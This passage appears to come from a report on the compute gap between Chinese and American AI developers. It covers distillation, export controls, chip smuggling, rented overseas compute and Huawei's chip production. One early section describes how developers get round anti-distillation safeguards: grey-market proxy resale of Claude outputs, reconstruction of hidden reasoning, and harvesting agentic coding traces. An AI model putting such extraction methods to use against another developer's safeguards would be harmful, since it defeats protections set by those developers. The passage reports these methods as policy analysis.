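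Epoch AI therefore looked for broader comparisons. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods its developers used. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they imitate, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. From this limited evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it. Saif Khan, co-author of the 2020 CSET report on AI chips, estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. These findings are compatible with IFP's figure, but IFP and Epoch AI both rely on the R1 experiments, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to.

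ChinaTalk suspects that followers gain more than 6.5 months, because they save in other ways too. Frontier developers pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply months later. If these savings are large, IFP's numbers are harder to reconcile with the observed lag. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation from a 13-month compute lead already gives roughly the lag that most observers report, and further savings should make it shorter. Either distillation recovers less than half of the lead, or compute alone would have given the Americans more than 13 months.

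Some of the models behind MIRI's catch-up rates are distilled, so anyone who combines those rates with IFP's estimate counts part of the saving twice.

### The defences of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automatic classifiers to detect extraction attempts. Anthropic has also begun to charge for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. The Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says that testers trying to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed 54 percent of the time and now succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

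These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the safeguards. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Training on these reconstructions greatly improved other models.

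Hiding a model's reasoning gives the least protection against copying in agentic coding. Customers have to see which files the model edits and which commands it runs, since most of this happens on their own computers. A developer trying to copy the model can collect these sequences of actions, test which ones produced working code, and then apply its own reinforcement learning.

If the defences against distillation hold, IFP's estimate implies that China's lag should lengthen, though not immediately, because existing models keep the capabilities they have gained. Tom's Hardware already reports estimates that the lag may grow to nine months. The US government has also tightened access to rented chips, so a longer lag alone would not be enough to determine how much distillation had helped Chinese developers.

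### Whether a copier can draw level

A copier has to wait for the original. However cheap copying becomes, its lag can't be shorter than the time the frontier developer keeps the model in-house plus the time it takes to collect the data and train on them. ChinaTalk estimates that counting models from their public release understates the American lead by about two months. With a three-month training run, the minimum is about five months, excluding data collection, though a developer that only fine-tunes an existing model needs less. Frontier developers can raise this minimum by releasing their models later or only to selected customers.

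To get below it, the copier has to add something of its own, for example by distilling a model and then continuing with reinforcement learning until the copy is better than the original at some task. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, argues that this already happens. He disputes the claim in an April 2026 White House memorandum that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. But overtaking on one task is much easier than overtaking in general, and it takes compute for reinforcement learning, which a restricted developer is short of. Distillation might still help indirectly, because a developer can put the money it saves on catching up into original research.

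Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, thinks the indirect effect of distillation is harmful. In July 2026 he told his staff that the company would not distil other developers' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap, and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" the frontier that way. The Information reported another reason for the ban, which was that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Researchers at Chinese companies have a related worry that getting models to build their own successors may take sophisticated infrastructure, which a company that has relied on copying will not have built.

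Zhang acknowledged that doing without distillation was leaving ByteDance behind. The company can afford to offer weaker models for a while because it earns its money elsewhere. It may also need distillation less than others. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that Chinese start-ups copy mainly because they lack good data, while developers inside large technology companies can draw on user data from the company's other products.

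## Whether denied hardware stays frozen

Scharre's tenfold penalty for 2027 holds only if a dollar buys the restricted developer no more computation in 2027 than it did in 2020. Chinese developers have done better than that, because they have bought and rented American chips much newer than the A100, and obtained more through smugglers, while Huawei and other Chinese companies have released their own chips.

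If the restricted developer's chips also improve, the penalty grows only with the difference between the two rates. Let g be the pace at which its price-performance improves, as a fraction of the frontier's pace and counted in doublings. Then

cost penalty = 2^((1 − g) × (year − 2020) / 2.1)

With g at zero this is Scharre's projection. The table shows what happens to his figures for 2027 at other values.

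| Pace of the restricted developer's chips | Penalty in 2027 | Cost of keeping pace in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10.1 | $37 billion |
| A quarter of the frontier's pace | 5.7 | $21 billion |
| Half | 3.2 | $12 billion |
| Three quarters | 1.8 | $6.5 billion |

If the restricted developer's chips improve at half the frontier's pace, the penalty is the square root of what it would be if they stayed frozen, so even mediocre progress removes most of it. The penalty still rises every year unless those chips improve as fast as the frontier's.

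### Where China's computing power comes from

Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined speed on paper. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies can use 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and before the latest American rule it expected 8.8 million in 2027. The companies rent 1 million of the 4.6 million from data centres abroad, and the institute expected the rented amount to reach 2.8 million. In the institute's estimate, as reported by the Hindustan Times, rented computing makes up nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips a fifth. Chinese chips and legal imports make up the remaining 55 percent or so.

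About 45 percent of the supply therefore comes through two routes that Scharre's projection excludes. The institute also expected American designs to provide about 65 percent of the total in 2027.

Other estimates differ because they count different things. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including both chips inside China and chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's newer model puts the rented share at about a fifth, or a third when counting only clusters large enough to train the most advanced AI models.

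### Legal purchases

Chinese companies could still buy a succession of chips under American export controls. Nvidia's H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, and the weaker H20 followed. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 largely on these two chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*.

The H20 was a much worse bargain. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth between its introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts those imports at only 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about $82,000 each. Washington lifted the restriction that July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports itself.

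In January 2026 the United States similarly began allowing licensed sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100. Exporters had to show that the sales would not come at the expense of American customers, and to submit the chips for independent testing in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) discusses this change alongside growing interest in Congress in restricting rented computing.

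Approval did not lead to deliveries. The newsletter AI Central describes a stalemate at customs, because the American terms required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad. In April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. A large number of H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong, and the Chinese government could let them in if the shortage gets bad enough.

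A projection that counted licensed H200s as Chinese supply would thus have been wrong for most of 2026. American controls are only partly responsible for the shortfall, because Beijing has also kept chips out to create a market for domestic ones. In the model, P_R is therefore lower than American policy allows, and it could rise if Beijing changed its policy.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, roughly a third of the computing power then in the country. The 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines evidence from indictments and press investigations of chips disappearing from legitimate supply chains with reporting on how many dealers there are in the Chinese grey market and how much they sell.

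The public allegations, many of them unproven in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of it but allows for 10 to 80 percent, which is why the interval is so wide.

Smuggling affects the penalty because it can supply frontier chips. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s from Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation. A developer that obtains these pays a markup for frontier hardware instead of falling further behind each year.

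### Renting abroad

A developer that rents time on a Blackwell chip in Malaysia also gets frontier hardware, and until recently could do so openly. The October 2023 rule forbade exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention selling such an entity time on them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

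ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the rented capacity usable for frontier training at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips. The developers could only have rented those chips or bought them from smugglers.

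On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule against this practice, and it took effect three days later. The rule uses the same measure of processing power as the 2022 controls, which require a licence for a single chip that scores 4,800. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give access to more than 12 million on that measure to a company that is based in China or has its ultimate parent there. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo.

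The threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s, which can together perform 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second, a tenth of the speed of the cluster assumed earlier for GPT-4. At the same utilisation, a developer just under the limit would need about 2.7 years for a training run of GPT-4's size, instead of 97 days. It can still run experiments and serve a modest number of users, but it cannot train a frontier model on that hardware.

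Splitting the work across linked sites does little to avoid the rule, which counts their combined computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers need a licence even when an intermediary uses the chips to train a model and then provides it to a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

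Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts renting them to Chinese clients. Operators who already rent to such clients have 90 days to get a licence. The bureau says these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a claim that surprised much of the industry.

Suppliers also need a licence for any advanced AI chip they send to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the sale is reported monthly. The rule is meant to make smuggling harder.

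How much rented computing the rule will stop is uncertain. ChinaTalk lists several weak points:

- The rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to address this.
- Officials decide each application case by case, and the rule names no criteria.
- Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose the next video, needs no licence. A large tenant could claim that exemption for chips it also uses for other work.
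- Nobody knows how strictly the Commerce Department will enforce any of it.

ChinaTalk estimates that every additional 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops will delay China's frontier computing by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. The six months in its title therefore correspond to stopping somewhat more than half of rented computing. This is the delay in Chinese companies reaching a given amount of compute. The delay in capability should be shorter because algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Under the lag formula, a developer that suddenly lost a third of its compute would fall only about two months further behind at Scharre's growth rates.

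### Who is exposed to the rule

About 94 percent of the overseas computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants is at three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor. DayOne, which operates the two largest, earns 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent shortly before the rule came out. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but the bureau returned the applications without a decision.

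ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are the largest tenants, but they are less vulnerable than DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai because they have much larger stockpiles of Nvidia chips, more income from other businesses and better access to the best domestic chips. The Hindustan Times notes that the latter four must keep releasing new models to raise the money they need to operate. Companies that only build applications on others' models have been affected very little, according to The Straits Times.

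China's large technology companies have begun to shift their spending toward domestic chips. Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing in 2027 and may shift up to half of it to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba is moving part of its budget to its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance plans to spend more on chips it designs itself. None had settled the amounts, because they were waiting to see how Washington would enforce the rule.

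### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

For these companies, the cost of keeping pace increasingly depends on what domestic chips can do. Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory and is more useful for training.

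Epoch AI compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300. With 4-bit numbers, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast. It costs about $40,000, and Epoch AI assumes the 950DT costs about $20,000, so the B300 gives 3.4 times as much computation per dollar. The gap is narrower with the longer numbers that developers mostly use for training. With 8-bit numbers, the 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, and *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates the B300 at about 2.5 H100s. The B300 is therefore about five times as fast at twice the price, which gives 2.5 times as much computation per dollar.

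The two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. In reinforcement learning the model generates a lot of text, and the speed of generation is often limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic, so the domestic penalty for that kind of training could be lower than 2.5 on paper. In practice, Huawei's less mature software wastes more of the chip's speed, so the real gap is probably wider on every measure.

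These figures also give a rough estimate of g. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's speed at a third of its price. Both chips came out in 2022, so Huawei's price-performance was then about equal to the frontier's. In the four years since, frontier price-performance would have grown 3.7-fold at Scharre's rate. If the gap is now 2.5, Huawei's price-performance has grown about 1.5-fold, which is 30 percent as many doublings as the frontier. If the gap is 3.4, Huawei's price-performance has hardly improved.

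So Huawei has done worse than the half-speed assumption, which lowers the 2027 penalty to 3.2. Its penalty is still well below Scharre's because it started level in 2022, while his freeze implies a start two years behind. The estimate also depends on the 950DT's assumed price of $20,000. At $15,000, the gap on 8-bit numbers would be 1.9.

Huawei has promised faster progress. It plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and the Ascend 970, and has scheduled the 970 for late 2028. It recently moved up the release of the 960DT, a version for training, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips, and Alibaba says it is training the next Qwen models on T-Head chips. If V5 succeeds, it will be the best evidence so far that a Chinese developer can train a frontier-scale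 model mainly on domestic hardware.

Doubling the performance of each chip does not necessarily double performance per dollar, though. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot shrink transistors much further without equipment that the controls deny it, and Epoch AI expects its next process to fit only 20 percent more transistors into the same area. Huawei will therefore have to get most of the planned fourfold gain by putting more silicon into each package, which makes the chip more expensive to produce.

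Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and it is also using denser processes. Epoch AI expects the gap in speed per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, and expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. If the delay in price-performance is about the same, the penalty for using Huawei's chips stays at a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 at Scharre's rate. This is close to the gap calculated from the prices.

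### What happens to the price of an old chip

A developer confined to old chips may pay less for them than they originally cost. Where anyone can buy new chips, owners of old ones have to lower their prices until the old chips offer roughly as much computation per dollar. If price-performance improves tenfold between 2020 and 2027, a chip that cost $10,000 in 2020 should sell for about $1,000 in 2027, or somewhat less because it uses more electricity for the same work. A developer buying at that price would spend hardly any more on hardware than one buying new chips, but would need ten times as many chips.

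Chinese companies are largely shut out of that market because the controls apply to used A100s as well as new ones. Inside China, the price depends on local supply and demand. Epoch AI found that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

For each chip with an available price, the table compares the price per H100-equivalent of speed with the B300's.

| Chip and source | Cost per H100-equivalent | Penalty |
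|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 at about $40,000 | $16,000 | 1 |
| B300 from a smuggler, at 1.5 to 2 times that price | $24,000–32,000 | 1.5–2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT at an assumed $20,000 | $40,000 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia H20, legal imports in 2024 and 2025 | $82,000 | 5 |

The H20 looks so expensive partly because Nvidia limited its arithmetic speed to comply with export rules. It had fast memory, and companies bought it largely to run models rather than to train them. The comparison is also with a chip released after the H20. Compared with an H100, which cost about $25,000 in the cases Epoch AI collected, the H20 cost 3.3 times as much per unit of arithmetic performance.

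None of these sources costs ten times the frontier price, and competition between them should keep prices below that level while supplies last. A developer has little reason to pay a smuggler more per operation than it would pay Huawei for an equivalent chip. But if Huawei has sold out, its prices no longer limit what smugglers can charge. The resale figures are probably too low for 2027 because they date from before the November 2026 rule, which forces companies that used to rent abroad to compete for the same limited supply.

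### The average penalty

A developer that draws on several sources pays the average of their penalties, weighted by how much compute each provides. Take the Institute for Progress's 45 percent for rented and smuggled computing, and suppose that the developer gets all of this at the frontier price and pays Scharre's tenfold penalty on the rest. The average is

0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 10 = 5.95

or about 6. If the cheap 45 percent disappears and the developer has to replace it, the penalty is 10 again.

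The shares must be shares of compute, not spending. If the developer spent 45 percent of its money at the frontier price, it would get nearly nine tenths of its compute that way, and the average penalty would be only a factor of 2.

With the prices in the table, the average is far lower. This assumes the developer rents a quarter of its compute at the frontier price, gets a fifth from smugglers at 1.75 times that price, and pays Huawei's penalty of 2.5 on the remaining 55 percent. It also assumes older Nvidia chips cost the same as Huawei's. The table below also shows the result with Epoch AI's gap of 3.4.

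| Sources available | Average penalty, Huawei at 2.5 | Average penalty, Huawei at 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| No renting abroad | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Huawei only | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Scharre's formula gives 7.2 for 2026. If a frontier run costs $500 million, an average penalty of 2.0 to 2.5 puts the cost of keeping pace at $1 billion to $1.25 billion, assuming equally good methods. The AI Futures Project had earlier tentatively estimated an even smaller penalty, with the controls making compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies.

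The hardware penalty varies widely between companies, which a national average doesn't show. A start-up that rented all its training compute abroad had almost no penalty before November 2026. If it now has to use Huawei's chips on the same budget, its compute falls by a factor of 2.5, and its lag grows by about five months under the lag formula. A company that already trained on domestic chips isn't directly affected, but it will face more competition for them.

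The average also understates what it costs to expand, because the cheap sources are limited. If the developer in the first example wants twice as much compute and can get no more at the frontier price, it pays ten times that price for every additional chip, and its average penalty rises from 6 to 8. A developer trying to match a growing frontier faces this every year, so the price of the next chip matters more to it than the average price of the chips it already has.

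## Whether spending more can replace better chips

The penalties calculated so far assume that ten times as many chips do ten times the work and that a developer with enough money can always find a seller. Scharre called this naive but did not estimate how much error it would add to his projection.

### Why ten times the chips do less than ten times the work

The loss shows up in utilisation, which engineers calculate from the number of tokens a cluster processes:

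utilisation = tokens per second × operations per token / peak operations per second

Training a model takes about six operations per token for every parameter it uses, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Two of these produce the prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters.

If the frontier developer achieves utilisation u_F and the restricted developer achieves u_R, the cost penalty is multiplied by u_F/u_R. With utilisation of 40 percent for the frontier developer and 30 percent for the restricted developer, a tenfold penalty becomes 10 × 40/30, or about thirteenfold. If the restricted developer achieves 20 percent instead, the penalty becomes twentyfold.

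Large clusters lose time mainly because chips must exchange results before starting the next step. The *Guide* puts this overhead at 10 to 15 percent with only 64 chips. Developers often also divide a large model's layers among groups of chips, each of which passes its results to the next. The last group sits idle when a batch starts and the first sits idle when it ends, which wastes another 15 to 25 percent with four groups. Assigning chips to a job at random, without regard to their location, can also slow it down two- to threefold on a cluster of 512. A developer that replaces each new chip with ten old ones has to divide the work into more pieces, so more data must cross the network.

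Slow memory causes a similar loss. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out that a chip waiting for data from memory can appear busy to monitoring software while doing little arithmetic.

More chips also mean more breakdowns. Suppose each chip fails on average once every 50,000 hours, a little under six years, and each failure stops the whole cluster for five minutes. A cluster of 25,000 chips runs for two hours between failures and loses 4 percent of its time. A cluster of 250,000 runs for only 12 minutes and loses nearly 30 percent. Developers can reduce the loss with spare machines and faster recovery, but that takes engineering work and more hardware.

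New chips have these problems too. The developers of a model called Beam trained it on Nvidia's B300s and achieved 21 percent utilisation in steady operation (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Slow warm-up after restarts lowered the average to 18 percent, reducing throughput by a seventh.

Instead of buying more chips, a restricted developer could train for longer, but the frontier advances in the meantime. At Scharre's growth rates, the frontier's effective compute triples in six months, so a developer that extends a run from three months to nine triples its own compute but gets no closer to the frontier. On these assumptions, the best length is about five and a half months, which raises the developer's compute relative to the frontier by only a sixth compared with a three-month run.

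### Training on Huawei's chips

Huawei has shown that a large cluster of its own chips can achieve respectable utilisation. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 percent on about 6,000 Ascend chips, for a model that performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1. This is higher than Beam's 21 percent, although the models differ, but each Ascend still did less work because its peak speed is much lower. If the Ascends were 910Bs, which run at a third of an H100's speed, each did about 100 trillion useful operations per second, compared with about 470 trillion for each of Beam's B300s.

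The cluster was also small by frontier standards. On the same assumption, a training run of GPT-4's size would have taken it about 13 months. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips before trying Ascend again with V5.

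Much of the difference comes from software, which a developer can improve without new chips. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system generated 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Chinese developers have a strong incentive to find such gains on Huawei's chips, and Huawei learns what to fix from the problems they run into. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's software competitive, though it is still years behind Nvidia's.

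Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. In Nvidia's current racks, 72 chips can all send data to one another at 900 gigabytes per second, but traffic between racks drops to 100. Huawei connects 384 chips at 400 gigabytes per second, and planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips in late 2026. In the larger system, distant chips have to share links that can become congested. The system could work well if the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips, but Huawei has not published the measurements outsiders need to judge this.

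### The energy cost

Older chips use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the computing power and electricity use of a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. The table compares the data centre with OpenAI's chips, using Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and with the world total, using The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

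| Chips | H100-equivalents | Electrical power | Power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW | 2.1 kW |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 1.9 GW | 1.1 kW |
| World, January 2026 | over 15 million | over 10 GW | about 0.7 kW |

Huawei's older chips need roughly two to three times as much power, though the Horinger figure leaves out cooling and the other two may not count power in quite the same way. Horinger uses about 2.1 trillionths of a joule per 16-bit operation at peak speed, or 7 trillionths at 30 percent utilisation.

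Electricity adds little to the cost of training. Running one H100-equivalent at Horinger for a year takes about 18,400 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $1,100 at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site cost $6.4 billion to build and equip, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, so four years of electricity would add less than 6 percent to the capital cost.

### When there are no more chips to buy

A developer can overcome lower utilisation and higher power use by spending more, so both can be expressed as a larger penalty. A limit on the number of chips can't be expressed this way, because if factories cannot produce more this year, a higher bid only takes chips from another buyer. When every buyer bids more, prices rise and the total supply stays the same.

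Chinese buyers are already paying more for scarce chips. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that the price of the Ascend 950PR had risen by about 20 percent and that planned production of 750,000 chips was expected to fall short of demand. In September, the Russian technology site CNews reported that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent in two months, and that memory costs were holding the manufacturers back.

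A developer could have enough money to keep pace and still lack the chips to train the model. Scharre projects that keeping pace in 2027 would cost $37 billion, for a training run of 8 × 10^27 FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation over 100 days, that run would occupy about 3.1 million H100-equivalents. This is two thirds of the computing power that the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese companies can use in 2026, and about 3.5 times what Huawei will produce that year.

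Actual frontier runs are much smaller than Scharre projected. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4's, the largest publicly known, would use about 195,000 H100-equivalents, or two and a half sites like Horinger. A large Chinese company could assemble that much by outbidding others. The dollar projection therefore still makes sense for one company doing one run of that size, but several companies could not do this at once without a larger national supply of chips.

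Where supply is fixed, it is more useful to ask how much compute a developer can get and how far behind that leaves it. The lag formula applies here because it uses only the compute ratio, not a price.

### Memory, wafers and yield

High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's output more than anything else. This memory is a stack of chips that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data very quickly. Since December 2024 the United States has barred the three main producers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, from selling it to China.

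Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It arrives at the total by estimating the supply of memory for each type:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
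| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Together, these chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Nvidia's production of 23 million for the year. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

Even the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may be too high. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. The largest, CXMT, has sent customers samples of its newest type, HBM3E, but only 20 to 30 percent of its output works, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. The Hindustan Times puts the usable share of the older HBM3 at a fifth.

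CXMT has money to expand. It made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and is building new factories. Epoch AI cites a forecast that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it starts each month for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. More spending can therefore increase supply over several years, but even a wafer already in production takes about five months to become part of a finished chip.

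Smuggled memory would help more quickly if Huawei could get enough of it. Epoch AI considers a case where Huawei smuggles ten times as much memory as China can supply it with in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei would then produce about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

Processors themselves seem to be a less urgent limit. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for processes of 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon from which Huawei assembles its chips, would take no more than 20,000 wafers a month. But as Tom's Hardware notes, SMIC also has to use its capacity for phone processors and for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. TrendForce also reports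 that SMIC's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process is still N+2, which is older than the N+3 process used for the 950PR.

Yield falls as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, a 137-square-millimetre phone processor has a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same calculation gives 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C and 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in the 950. Choosing smaller dies gives Huawei more working silicon from each wafer but less computing power in each chip.

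The think tank CFR claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's figures contradict this, since a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia will produce that year. CFR also estimates, more usefully, that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

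### China's total and America's

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. The US share is about seven times China's. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports an earlier estimate that put China's share at 15 percent and the gap at about fivefold.

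China's total AI computing power is uncertain. Tao cites a Chinese industry conference's figure of 788 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies a total of about 2 million by the end of that year. The Chinese figure may leave out smuggled chips, and half a year of growth would explain part of the gap. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because China discloses little and the data include only verified systems.

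Epoch AI's shares also depend on where the chips are, so they exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress includes those rented chips in its figure of 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The November 2026 rule on renting abroad should bring the results of the two methods closer together.

China has to keep adding chips quickly just to maintain its share. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's unit output will not quite double in 2026.

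A national total is much larger than any developer's budget. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, about as much as Epoch AI attributes to all of China.

China's chips are also spread over many sites. Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has 81,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the world's largest site had in August 2024. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest site has since doubled every seven months.

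### Experiments, reinforcement learning and users

A developer cannot use all of its chips for the final training run. Press reports collected by Epoch AI indicate that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training in 2024, $1.8 billion on running its models and $1 billion, spread over several years, on research. In 2025 it used about half of its compute to serve users and the other half for research and development, including all training.

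Spending on research compute can grow even while final training runs, which are a small part of it, shrink. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

If final runs still took a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2025, they took a twentieth of its total compute. A run of Grok 4's size uses as much compute as 53,000 H100-equivalents provide in a year. A developer that divided its compute the same way would need about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to do one such run a year, more than Huawei's entire production for 2026. A follower could manage with fewer because it needs fewer experiments and may have fewer users, but it would still need several times as many chips as the final run alone requires.

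Experiments also use chips less efficiently, which Epoch AI attributes to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. A developer that pays a tenfold penalty for each chip also pays that penalty for these idle hours.

Reinforcement learning has a further cost because the model has to generate many attempts at a problem before it can learn from them. The *Beam* report notes that the chips doing the training depend on a steady supply of finished attempts. Generating these attempts requires memory bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind than in computing power. In 2026 Nvidia will ship nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei could if it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, but 71 times as much memory bandwidth.

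Chinese companies have had to choose between training and serving users. The Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek began restricting its chatbot in mid-November 2026, with limits that included the length of documents it would read, to free computing power for training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July, shortly after it released Kimi K3, and apologised in October for limiting use after an update. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because of the shortage of computing power.

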